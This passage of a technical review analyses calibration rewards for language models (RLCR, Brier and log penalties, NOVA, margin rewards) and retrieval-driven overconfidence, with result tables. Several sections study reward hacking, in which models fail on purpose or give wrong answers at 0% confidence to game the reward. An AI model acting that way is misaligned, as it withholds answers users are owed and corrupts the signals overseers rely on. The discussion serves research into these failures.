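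Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which penalizes wrong answers. A correct answer scores 1, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. If a model takes this quiz at every threshold $t$ and answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds $t$, a weighted sum of its scores satisfies all three conditions. With weights of $2(1-t)$, the sum is exactly RLCR's reward, so RLCR in effect tests whether the model's stated confidence correctly indicates when to answer at every level of risk.

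To see whether models exploit bad rewards in practice, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA and on their own version of HotpotQA-Modified, which removes two paragraphs at random. Questions are harder if the removed paragraphs were relevant. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Reward | Modified, easy | Modified, medium | Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 65.7 |
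| Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Brier penalty, doubled | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Log penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 64.7 |
| Log penalty, weighted by 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 65.4 |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The results on HotpotQA-Modified largely follow the theory. A model gets a better expected score by failing deliberately when its chance of success is below 65% under the log penalty, or below 50% under the doubled Brier penalty. The log penalty reduced accuracy more, and under both penalties accuracy fell by a larger share on harder questions. In some responses, the model answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

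On ordinary HotpotQA, the same two rewards lowered accuracy by at most one point, probably because the model's typical chance of answering correctly was close to or above both thresholds. A reward that barely lowers accuracy on one dataset can therefore greatly lower it on a harder version of the same questions.

The threshold doesn't fully predict when a model will game the reward. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero, while a model trained for correctness alone scored between 39% and 53%. But on the hard questions in another mathematics set, BigMath, the doubled Brier penalty lowered accuracy only from 32.3% to 31.9%, even though most attempts were unlikely to succeed. A model may not learn during training that deliberate failure earns a higher reward, and it has to learn this before it can game the reward.

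This may help to explain why Damani and colleagues found no gaming when they used the log penalty on HotpotQA-Modified. The model trained with the log penalty answered 59.5% of standard HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But standard HotpotQA provides all the evidence, so it is a poor test of whether a model gives up when evidence is missing. In an artificial task designed to be mostly guesswork, the model trained with the log penalty gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, while the RLCR model reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

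The 0.19 weighting makes the log penalty safe because it lowers the threshold for deliberate failure to about 0.5%, below any confidence the model could state. A log penalty is therefore usable if its weight is small and the model cannot state confidences very close to 0 or 100%.

Rewards that satisfy the three conditions can still bias a model's errors in different directions. RLCR penalises confidence equally whether it is 20 points too high or 20 points too low. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of $q$ for a correct answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. If the true probability is 60%, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while stating 40% lowers it by 0.038. Under this reward, a model that can't judge its chances exactly should therefore lean towards underconfidence.

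Across the three models and four datasets, rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less overconfident models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. But lower confidence can come with lower accuracy. With the reward just described, Qwen2.5-3B lost about 2 points of accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified and between 13 and 20 points on DeepMath, even though a model never gains from failing deliberately under that reward.

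## Overconfidence caused by search and retrieved passages

A model that can look things up usually answers more questions correctly, but it can also become more overconfident. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of questions correctly from memory, with an average reported confidence of 60%. With retrieved passages, it answers 45% correctly and its average confidence rises to 90%. Accuracy has risen by 15 points and confidence by 30, so overconfidence has grown from 30 points to 45.

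A search nearly always returns text, whether or not it answers the question, and text on the right topic tends to repeat the question's words. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the passages contained too little information. *SMARTCAL* (2024) found that one model tended to report 80% confidence whenever it used its search tool. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey that found that stated confidence becomes more inflated as an agent's context grows.

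The resulting overconfidence can be large. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested web-searching models on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions for browsing agents. When the models reported 90% to 94% confidence, at most 53% of their answers were right. Their confidence was still useful for ranking answers, since almost none of the answers below 70% confidence were right.

### Calibration with and without retrieval

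Retrieval doesn't always increase ECE. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with and without Wikipedia passages. One retriever, BM25, matches keywords, and the other, Contriever, matches meaning. These are the average ECEs of the four models' verbalised confidence:

| Dataset | No passages | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
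| HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Natural Questions | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Bamboogle | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Retrieval lowered ECE on the three datasets that mostly ask for names, dates and other facts, presumably because more answers were right. It didn't lower ECE on StrategyQA, where Geva and colleagues had found that retrieved text left accuracy unchanged. Even with retrieved passages, ECE was near 0.5 on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, which is very poor.

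Retrieval can affect other measures of confidence differently. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) tested estimates based on token probabilities and repeated samples. When a passage should have made the model less certain, most of these estimates showed it becoming more certain. Liu and colleagues note that the ECE of such estimates rose with retrieval, while the ECE of verbalised confidence fell in their own tests.

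### Which passages do the damage

To find out what makes confidence unreliable, Liu and colleagues gave models the correct passage either alone or with two others. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three kinds of extra passage: irrelevant ones, ones on the right topic that don't answer the question, and ones that support a wrong answer. The table shows ECE for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, averaged over the three possible positions of the correct passage. The last column shows which way average confidence moved.

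| Passages | Llama, Natural Questions | Llama, Bamboogle | DeepSeek, Natural Questions | DeepSeek, Bamboogle | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.144 | 0.079 | |
| With irrelevant | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.088 | Up |
| With relevant but unhelpful | 0.195 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.106 | Up |
| With contradicting | 0.480 | 0.419 | 0.509 | 0.342 | About the same |

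When passages contradicted each other, the models picked one of the competing answers and stayed about as confident as they were without the contradiction. ECE rose by 26 to 37 points, so accuracy must have fallen by roughly that much.

Irrelevant and unhelpful passages, by contrast, made the models more confident without adding information, but their effect on ECE was much smaller. Liu and colleagues put the 95% margin of error at about 0.035 for Natural Questions and 0.08 for Bamboogle, so only Llama's increase on Natural Questions is clearly larger than the margin of error. Some of that increase could also come from the longer prompt, because the number of passages rose from one to three.

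Passage order affects discrimination. On Natural Questions with contradicting passages, Llama's AUROC was 0.48 when the correct passage came first and 0.71 when it came last, although ECE hardly changed. Comparisons between datasets should therefore use shuffled passages.

Bamboogle had the lower ECE of the two datasets when the models had the correct passage, but the highest of all four with a real retriever. Its questions were chosen partly because search engines get them wrong, so this high ECE probably comes more from missing evidence than from difficulty using it.

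### Training a model to judge its passages

Liu and colleagues' training method, NOVA, teaches a model to follow three rules:

- If the passages contradict each other, answer from memory and state the confidence that memory justifies.
- Ignore irrelevant passages.
- If no passage helps, answer from memory.

They built noisy sets of passages for HotpotQA training questions and had each model write 16 responses per question. Each response judged every passage, applied the rules, and gave an answer and a confidence. They discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the rules, then kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier penalty for each question. This left about 2,000 examples for supervised training.

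That last selection step is biased. After the other filters, Llama had about six responses left per question. If it is right a quarter of the time, at least one of the six is right in 1 − 0.75⁶ = 82% of cases. When all six state high confidence, a right answer, if there is one, gets the lowest penalty, so the model trains on a confident right answer to a question it usually gets wrong. ConfTuner and RLCR avoid this because they also train on the wrong answers.

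The bias may explain why training on the selected answers and confidences alone, without the reasoning, worked poorly. It lowered average ECE for Llama and Qwen2.5 but raised it for the two DeepSeek models, in one case from 0.44 to 0.52. With the reasoning included, average ECE fell for all four models. The next table averages the four models, first with passages constructed like those used in training and then with passages from Contriever:

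| Dataset | Constructed, before | Constructed, after | Contriever, before | Contriever, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| StrategyQA | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Bamboogle | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

With constructed passages, training reduced ECE by 24% to 31% on every dataset, so HotpotQA improved about as much as the others. With passages retrieved by Contriever, training reduced ECE by half on HotpotQA but only 27% on Natural Questions. The same trained models can therefore appear to transfer evenly or unevenly depending on the source of the passages.

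Liu and colleagues summarise the results as gains of 10.9% "in-domain" and 8.0% "out-of-distribution", both measured in points of ECE. The labels refer to the passages. The in-domain figure is an average over all four datasets, although the training questions came only from HotpotQA. The out-of-distribution figure covers Natural Questions and Bamboogle with five passages instead of three.

Just putting the rules in the prompt achieved about half of the 10.9-point reduction, but it worsened average AUROC for three of the four models. Training improved average AUROC for all four.

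The rule about contradictions can reduce accuracy. One test question is about which planet a character from *The Simpsons* comes from. The correct passage gives Rigel VII, and two others give different planets. Before training, Llama chose one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, it recognised the conflict, ignored all three passages, including the correct one, and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. The second answer is much better calibrated but still wrong.

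Average accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for three models but fell by about 5 for Llama, which also had the largest reduction in ECE, at 14.5 points. Lower accuracy should have increased Llama's ECE, so its average confidence probably fell by nearly 20 points.

### Underconfidence with a correct passage

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found that models can be underconfident when one of their passages is correct. They tested models of about 7 billion parameters on simple factual questions, using Llama for English and Qwen for Chinese. They tried nine measures of confidence and based their main analysis on agreement among 16 samples. These are its Brier scores, where "unhelpful" passages are search results that don't support the answer:

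| Passages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.250 |
| 10 unhelpful | 0.192 | 0.261 |
| 1 correct, 9 unhelpful | 0.026 | 0.078 |
| 1 correct, 19 unhelpful | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| 5 correct, 5 unhelpful | 0.010 | 0.150 |

Zhou and colleagues also sorted the questions by how reliably a model could answer them from memory. With one correct passage, the models were underconfident in every group except the questions they couldn't answer from memory. With only unhelpful passages, the models were strongly overconfident when they answered, but they also refused too often. Qwen2.5-7B refused 36% of the questions that it could usually answer from memory.

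Liu and colleagues found instead that models with a correct passage are overconfident if there is noise around it. Part of the difference comes from how confidence is measured. When a correct passage makes nearly every answer right, agreement among samples can be far too low but only slightly too high. For example, if 14 of 16 samples agree, confidence is 88%. If such answers are right 97% of the time, the model is underconfident by 9 points. A model that routinely states 95% or 100% would look much less underconfident, or even overconfident.

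Liu and colleagues' data support this explanation for some models. On Natural Questions with constructed passages, the untrained DeepSeek models had ECEs of 0.14 and 0.05 when confidence was measured by agreement, compared with 0.50 and 0.52 when the models stated it. For Qwen2.5, however, the two measures gave almost the same ECE (0.42 and 0.44), so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

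The studies also used different kinds of passages. Liu and colleagues wrote passages to support wrong answers, and those caused most of the harm to calibration. Zhou and colleagues chose passages that resembled the question but didn't deliberately make them contradict the correct one. Increasing the number of these passages from 9 to 19 barely changed the Brier score, which is consistent with the small effect of unhelpful passages in the NOVA experiment.

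The two studies also use different baselines. Zhou and colleagues compare a noisy set that includes the correct passage against no passages, while Liu and colleagues compare it against the correct passage alone. Such a set can easily be better than no passages but worse than the correct passage alone.

Two other differences explain less. Zhou and colleagues leave refusals out of the main calibration figures, which matters when all the passages are unhelpful. But Qwen2.5-7B refused no questions when it had a correct passage, so refusals can't explain its underconfidence there. Zhou and colleagues also use only single-hop questions, but most questions in Natural Questions are single-hop too, and Liu and colleagues still found overconfidence on that dataset.

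Zhou and colleagues' results for verbalised confidence would be the most direct comparison, but they are erratic. On the English questions, one prompt gave a Brier score of 0.208 with 9 unhelpful passages and 0.042 with 19. Adding unhelpful passages shouldn't improve the score that much, so the prompt or the extraction of the numbers may have affected the result.

They also tested whether training Qwen to refuse would improve calibration. When Qwen was given ten unhelpful passages, training it to say "I don't know" without passages worsened its Brier score from 0.325 to 0.408, while training it on examples with unhelpful passages improved the score to 0.216. But when one passage was correct, training with unhelpful passages worsened the Brier score from 0.079 to 0.164 and lowered the share of correct answers and proper refusals from 86% to 79%. This training apparently made Qwen rely less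 on good passages as well as bad ones.

### Search and code in the same model

In the studies above, the researchers chose the passages or ran the retriever for the model. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that decide when to use a tool. Its pilot compared Qwen2.5-3B answering directly, answering with a tool offered in the prompt, and answering after being trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool. The tool was search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

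They measured average confidence only on questions that the model got wrong in all three set-ups. Holding the questions fixed ensures that a change in confidence doesn't come from a change in which questions the model gets wrong. In the table, each cell gives accuracy on the whole dataset, then confidence on those wrong answers:

| Dataset | Tool | Direct answer | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
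|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

AIME is a mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a set of easier mathematics problems. Compared with direct answering, trained use of search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while trained use of code made it less confident. Both differences were statistically significant.

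Xuan and colleagues attribute this to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, which gives the model evidence of a mistake. A search returns text even when the text is useless, and the model may become more confident just because it searched.

The pilot doesn't report ECE, and higher confidence in wrong answers doesn't necessarily raise it. If the model was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, it was overconfident by about 72 points when it answered Natural Questions directly. After search training, its ECE on that dataset was 0.528, so the large rise in accuracy probably outweighed the rise in confidence. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by only 9 points, overconfidence stayed at roughly 70 points. So search can improve calibration over all answers while making the remaining errors harder to spot.

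The pilot also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, because it used different questions and training methods for search and code. After training with code, the model still had 87% to 89% confidence in its wrong answers, about the same as when it answered factual questions from memory. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that coding agents tend to look for evidence that their work is correct. When the agents assessed finished work, GPT had an ECE of 0.42 and Claude 0.37, so access to code didn't prevent overconfidence by itself. Telling them to look for bugs first lowered these to 0.30 and 0.24.

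Search does not always make confidence worse. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped forecasts about economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for politics and science. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models assigned confidence levels to scientific statements, and search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. However, this task doesn't test whether a model can judge its own answers, because the confidence levels describe how certain the statements are.

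### A calibration reward with a margin

Xuan and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train search agents to state better-calibrated confidence. They trained three models on a mixture of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They tested the models on both datasets and on SimpleQA Verified, which they hadn't used in training. *CalibraRL* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to calibrate models that answer from retrieved text.

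Their margin-separated reward gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The margin removes RLCR's tie between right and wrong answers at 0% confidence. But the reward encourages honest confidence only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. In general, the best confidence to state for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is

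$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)}$$

If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$ and $p$ is 60%, the model earns most by stating 43%.

With equal weights $\beta$, the formula simplifies to

$$R = (1+\beta)\left[a - \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}(q-a)^2\right]$$

The margin-separated reward is RLCR's reward with a smaller weight on the Brier penalty, multiplied by a constant. Xuan and colleagues also tested a Brier penalty with a weight of 1/3, and a margin-separated reward with $\beta = 1/2$ is exactly 1.5 times that reward. The 1/3 version therefore also separates the rewards for right and wrong answers. Any difference between the two rewards' results must come from the choice of weights, the scale of the reward or chance, so it can't show that a margin is better than no margin.

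The table compares ordinary search training, which rewards only correct answers and a valid format, with the margin-separated reward:

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, margin | ECE, ordinary | ECE, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | 43.1% | 45.5% | 0.528 | 0.303 |
| | HotpotQA | 27.4% | 29.2% | 0.699 | 0.286 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | 34.8% | 36.6% | 0.610 | 0.192 |
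| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 61.1% | 69.3% | 0.363 | 0.238 |
| | HotpotQA | 54.8% | 56.8% | 0.424 | 0.326 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | 40.7% | 40.9% | 0.441 | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | Natural Questions | 45.7% | 45.5% | 0.452 | 0.272 |
| | HotpotQA | 46.6% | 45.9% | 0.408 | 0.269 |
| | SimpleQA Verified | 42.2% | 41.8% | 0.287 | 0.106 |

Calibration training reduced the 3B model's ECE more on HotpotQA (by 0.41) than on Natural Questions (by 0.23), but it reduced the 7B and 4B models' ECE more on Natural Questions. An experiment with only one of these models could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which training dataset benefits more. On SimpleQA Verified, ECE fell by about two-thirds for all three models, a larger share than on either training dataset.

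Part of the 7B model's improvement in calibration on Natural Questions came from higher accuracy. ECE fell by 12.5 points while accuracy rose by 8.2, so if the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell by only about 4 points. The ordinary run may also have been a weak baseline, since a model trained with a penalty for excessive searching but no calibration reward reached 67.0% accuracy on the same dataset.

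Xuan and colleagues also compared their method with temperature scaling, which lowered the 3B model's ECE on Natural Questions only from 0.528 to 0.500. This was a weak test of rescaling because they fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to graded answers. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that training did more than lower the confidence scores. AUROC rose for all three models on all three datasets, including from 0.60 to 0.70 for the 3B model on Natural Questions.

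With live web search instead of the old copy of Wikipedia, the models answered between 70% and 85% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. Xuan and colleagues report that the calibration-trained models remained better calibrated, but better search would reduce overconfidence even without calibration training. The ordinary 3B model's average confidence was about 96% with the local search engine. If its confidence stayed the same while its accuracy rose from 35% to 76%, its overconfidence would fall from 61 percentage points to 20.

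The reward also helped a 3B model that used code. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500, but only from 0.69 to 0.57 on the 2024 AIME problems. Before calibration training, the model was about as badly calibrated on AIME as the search model was on HotpotQA, so difficult problems can outweigh any benefit from code's clearer feedback.

### When the plain Brier reward made models give up

The lowest ECEs came from the plain Brier reward, RLCR, but accuracy often fell sharply. These are the 3B model's results:

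| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, plain Brier | ECE, plain Brier | Brier score, plain Brier | AUROC, plain Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.1% | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| HotpotQA | 27.4% | 24.3% | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.902 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 34.8% | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.983 |

Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking through "safe failure", in which the model gives a wrong answer with very low confidence to avoid a penalty. The reported numbers fit that description well. If the model states 100% confidence for every right answer and some wrong ones, and 0% for the other wrong ones, its ECE equals its Brier score. The share of wrong answers given at 100% confidence then determines the AUROC, and the predicted values match the reported ones on all three datasets.

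On Natural Questions, the calibrated model gives 100% confidence on 31% of the questions and gets 71% of those right. It gives 0% confidence on the other 69% and gets none of them right. Its overall accuracy is therefore about 22%, compared with 43.1% for the ordinary model, so it must have failed on many questions it could have answered.

But the term "reward hacking" is misleading for Natural Questions, where the model received less of the reward it was trained on by failing than it would have by trying. The average RLCR reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, which for this model is 0.223 − 0.091 = 0.132. A model with the ordinary model's accuracy that stated 43% confidence for every answer would average 0.431² = 0.186.

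A more likely explanation is that the model got stuck during training. A wrong answer with 95% confidence scores −0.90, so a model that is often wrong can quickly improve its reward by stating 0%. Right and wrong answers then both score 0, so the reward no longer favors correct answers. Stating slightly higher confidence would fix this, but a model that almost always states 0% rarely produces higher values for training to reinforce. With a Brier weight of 1/3, a correct answer at 0% confidence still scores 2/3, and the 3B model kept its accuracy.

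This also helps explain why the result differs from Damani and colleagues' experiments, where RLCR hardly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA. Their model was given the passages and was usually right, whereas the 3B search agent had to find its own evidence and was usually wrong. The search agent therefore had much more reward to gain early in training by lowering its confidence to 0%.

With the plain Brier reward, the larger 7B model's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.2% on Natural Questions but fell from 54.8% to 48.7% on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA Verified, which wasn't in the training data, ECE dropped from 0.441 to 0.050, which would suggest almost perfect transfer if accuracy hadn't also fallen from 40.7% to 24.4%.

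## Why the same training helps some datasets more than others

Calibration training is hard to judge when it also changes accuracy, as it did for some of the search agents. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, RLCR barely changed accuracy on most datasets, so the effect on confidence is easier to see. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA-Modified, then tested it on ordinary HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on. The table compares RLCR, which penalises miscalibrated confidence, with RLVR, which rewards only correct answers:

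| Dataset | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | Change | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | −0.34 | −92% |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | −0.32 | −84% |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | −0.44 | −73% |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | −0.42 | −69% |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | −0.54 | −61% |
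| GSM8K | 80.1% | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.21 | +233% |

CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

Of the five datasets that improved, SimpleQA had the largest absolute fall in ECE (0.54) but the smallest percentage fall (61%). TriviaQA had the smallest absolute fall and the second-largest percentage fall. Which dataset benefited most therefore depends on whether we compare absolute or percentage falls. SimpleQA still had the worst calibration of all seven datasets after training.

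The two units give different results because the RLVR model's ECE started at different levels across datasets. The model stated nearly 100% confidence on every dataset, so its ECE was close to its error rate. On TriviaQA, no correction could have lowered ECE by more than its starting value of 0.38.

Suppose training lowers average confidence from 100% to $c$ on a dataset where accuracy stays at $a$. As long as the model remains overconfident, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from $1-a$ to $c-a$. The reduction, $1-c$, is the same at any accuracy, but as a fraction of the original gap it is $(1-c)/(1-a)$, which is larger when accuracy is higher. If $c$ drops below $a$, the model becomes underconfident, and if $c$ drops below $2a-1$, the gap is larger than before training. The value of $2a-1$ is 82% when accuracy is 91% and 22% when accuracy is 61%.

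Training therefore had little room to improve calibration on CommonsenseQA and a lot of room to worsen it. Damani and colleagues point out that the RLVR model's good ECE there is a coincidence, since a model that is always nearly certain will look calibrated wherever it is nearly always right. Even so, the RLVR model's confidence scores are more useful than RLCR's to a user who asks only such questions.

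### How far average confidence moved

Damani and colleagues don't report average confidence for each dataset, but ECE limits what it can be. Average confidence minus accuracy is the weighted sum of the gaps in the bins, and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values:

$$|\bar q - \bar a| = \left|\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\right| \le \text{ECE}$$

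Here $\bar q$ is average confidence and $\bar a$ is accuracy. RLCR's average confidence was therefore at most 46% on SimpleQA (12% accuracy plus 34 points) and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA (91% minus 30 points). On TriviaQA it was between 55% and 67%.

A bin's accuracy can exceed its confidence by no more than the accuracy itself, so underconfident bins can contribute at most 0.12 to the ECE on SimpleQA. Overconfident bins must therefore contribute at least 0.22, which means average confidence was at least 22%. Similarly, a bin's confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its error rate, so overconfident bins can contribute at most 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, and average confidence there was at most 79%.

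Accuracy was 79 points higher on CommonsenseQA than on SimpleQA, while average confidence was between 15 and 57 points higher. Whether the confidence gap was much smaller than the accuracy gap depends on how close the averages were to 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA.

The Brier scores help here, because the Brier score splits into four parts:

$$\text{Brier} = (\bar q - \bar a)^2 + \bar a(1-\bar a) + \text{Var}(q) - 2\bar a(1-\bar a)\,\Delta$$

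$\text{Var}(q)$ is the variance of the stated confidences, and $\Delta$ is how much higher average confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. The first part is the error from average confidence being too high or too low. The second is the error that remains if every answer gets the dataset's accuracy as its confidence. Spreading the confidences out adds error (the third part), and ranking the answers correctly offsets some or all of it (the fourth).

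If average confidence on SimpleQA was 46%, the first two parts of the Brier score add up to 0.22, compared with the reported score of 0.24. The remaining 0.02 would fit if confidence had a standard deviation of about 18 points and averaged about 6 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which is plausible for an AUROC of 0.60. If average confidence on CommonsenseQA was 61%, the same two parts add up to 0.17, which matches the reported score.

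Average confidence values far from these limits fit the summary figures less well. For the average on SimpleQA to be 30%, the standard deviation would have to exceed 30 points, and most of the right answers would have to fall in bins where the model was underconfident. That would be odd for a model that is right 12% of the time. So average confidence most likely rose by only 15 or 20 points while accuracy rose by 79. This is an inference from rounded figures, and anyone with the saved outputs could check it quickly.

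It would be a strong case of the hard-easy effect, one that persists after training meant to fix calibration. A milder version appears across languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. The models were almost perfectly calibrated on average on the English versions of the same items, so general overconfidence can't explain the gap.

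### Comparison with a constant 44%

How much did the RLCR model learn beyond a suitable level of confidence? One way to find out is to compare it with a model that has learned nothing else. RLCR's accuracy on held-out questions from HotpotQA-Modified, the distribution it trained on, was 44%. Imagine a model with RLCR's answers that states 44% for every one of them. Its scores follow from the constant-confidence formulas of Yang, Zhang and colleagues:

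| Dataset | AUROC, RLCR | ECE, constant 44% | ECE, RLCR | Brier, constant 44% | Brier, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| GPQA | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| MATH-500 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| SimpleQA | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
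| CommonsenseQA | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Using the same constant confidence for every answer gives an average ECE of 0.24 over the six datasets not used in training, compared with 0.46 for RLVR and 0.21 for RLCR. The constant therefore achieves almost all of RLCR's improvement over RLVR in average ECE. Its average Brier score is worse than RLCR's, at 0.26 compared with 0.21.

RLCR clearly beats a constant confidence of 44% on four datasets, but for different reasons. On TriviaQA, it tends to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its Brier score there is 0.20, while even a constant chosen with hindsight to match accuracy on that dataset would score 0.24. On CommonsenseQA, a constant 61% would score 0.17, the same as RLCR, so RLCR's advantage over 44% can come entirely from higher overall confidence. The model does rank CommonsenseQA answers well (AUROC of 0.73),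 but only 9% of them are wrong, so good ranking can't improve the Brier score by much.

On SimpleQA and GPQA, RLCR has a worse Brier score than the baseline that gives every answer the same confidence. RLCR's confidence varies from answer to answer, but this variation worsens the score because it is only weakly related to which answers are right.

One SimpleQA example from Damani and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, the RLVR model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but it wrote that it would need to look the winner up, remarked that the person it named is not well known in oceanography, and stated 25% confidence. Those doubts were justified, but 25% is still twice the model's accuracy on SimpleQA as a whole, and this was presumably one of its weaker answers. A doubtful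 answer on HotpotQA-Modified may well be right a quarter of the time, because the remaining paragraphs often narrow the possibilities, but the same doubts on SimpleQA should lead to a much lower number.

Average ECE also hides large differences between methods. Here are four of Damani and colleagues' methods and the constant, all averaged over the six other datasets:

| Method | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
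|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| RLCR with a log penalty | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Separate classifier, cross-entropy loss | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, then training only the analysis and confidence | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Constant 44% | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The first two methods discriminate much better than the next two, but ECE differs by at most 0.04. Almost any method that stops a model from assigning 100% confidence to every answer will get an average ECE in this range, because the six accuracies range from 12% to 91% and a middling confidence is never extremely far from any of them.

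Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR does better than the classifiers on new datasets: the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves during training, and the same network produces both the answer and the confidence. They tested only the first. When they told the RLCR model to skip the written analysis, its average ECE on the six datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. ECE on HotpotQA rose by a similar amount, from 0.03 to 0.09, so the analysis helps, but not especially on new datasets.

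### Two classifiers with opposite results

Damani and colleagues trained two versions of the separate classifier that rates the RLVR model's answers. Both started from the same base model, but one used cross-entropy (the log penalty) as its loss and the other used squared error (the Brier penalty). Accuracy is the same for both, because they rate the same answers:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, squared error | ECE, cross-entropy |
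|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| SimpleQA | 12.4% | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| GPQA | 39.5% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 0.42 | 0.18 |

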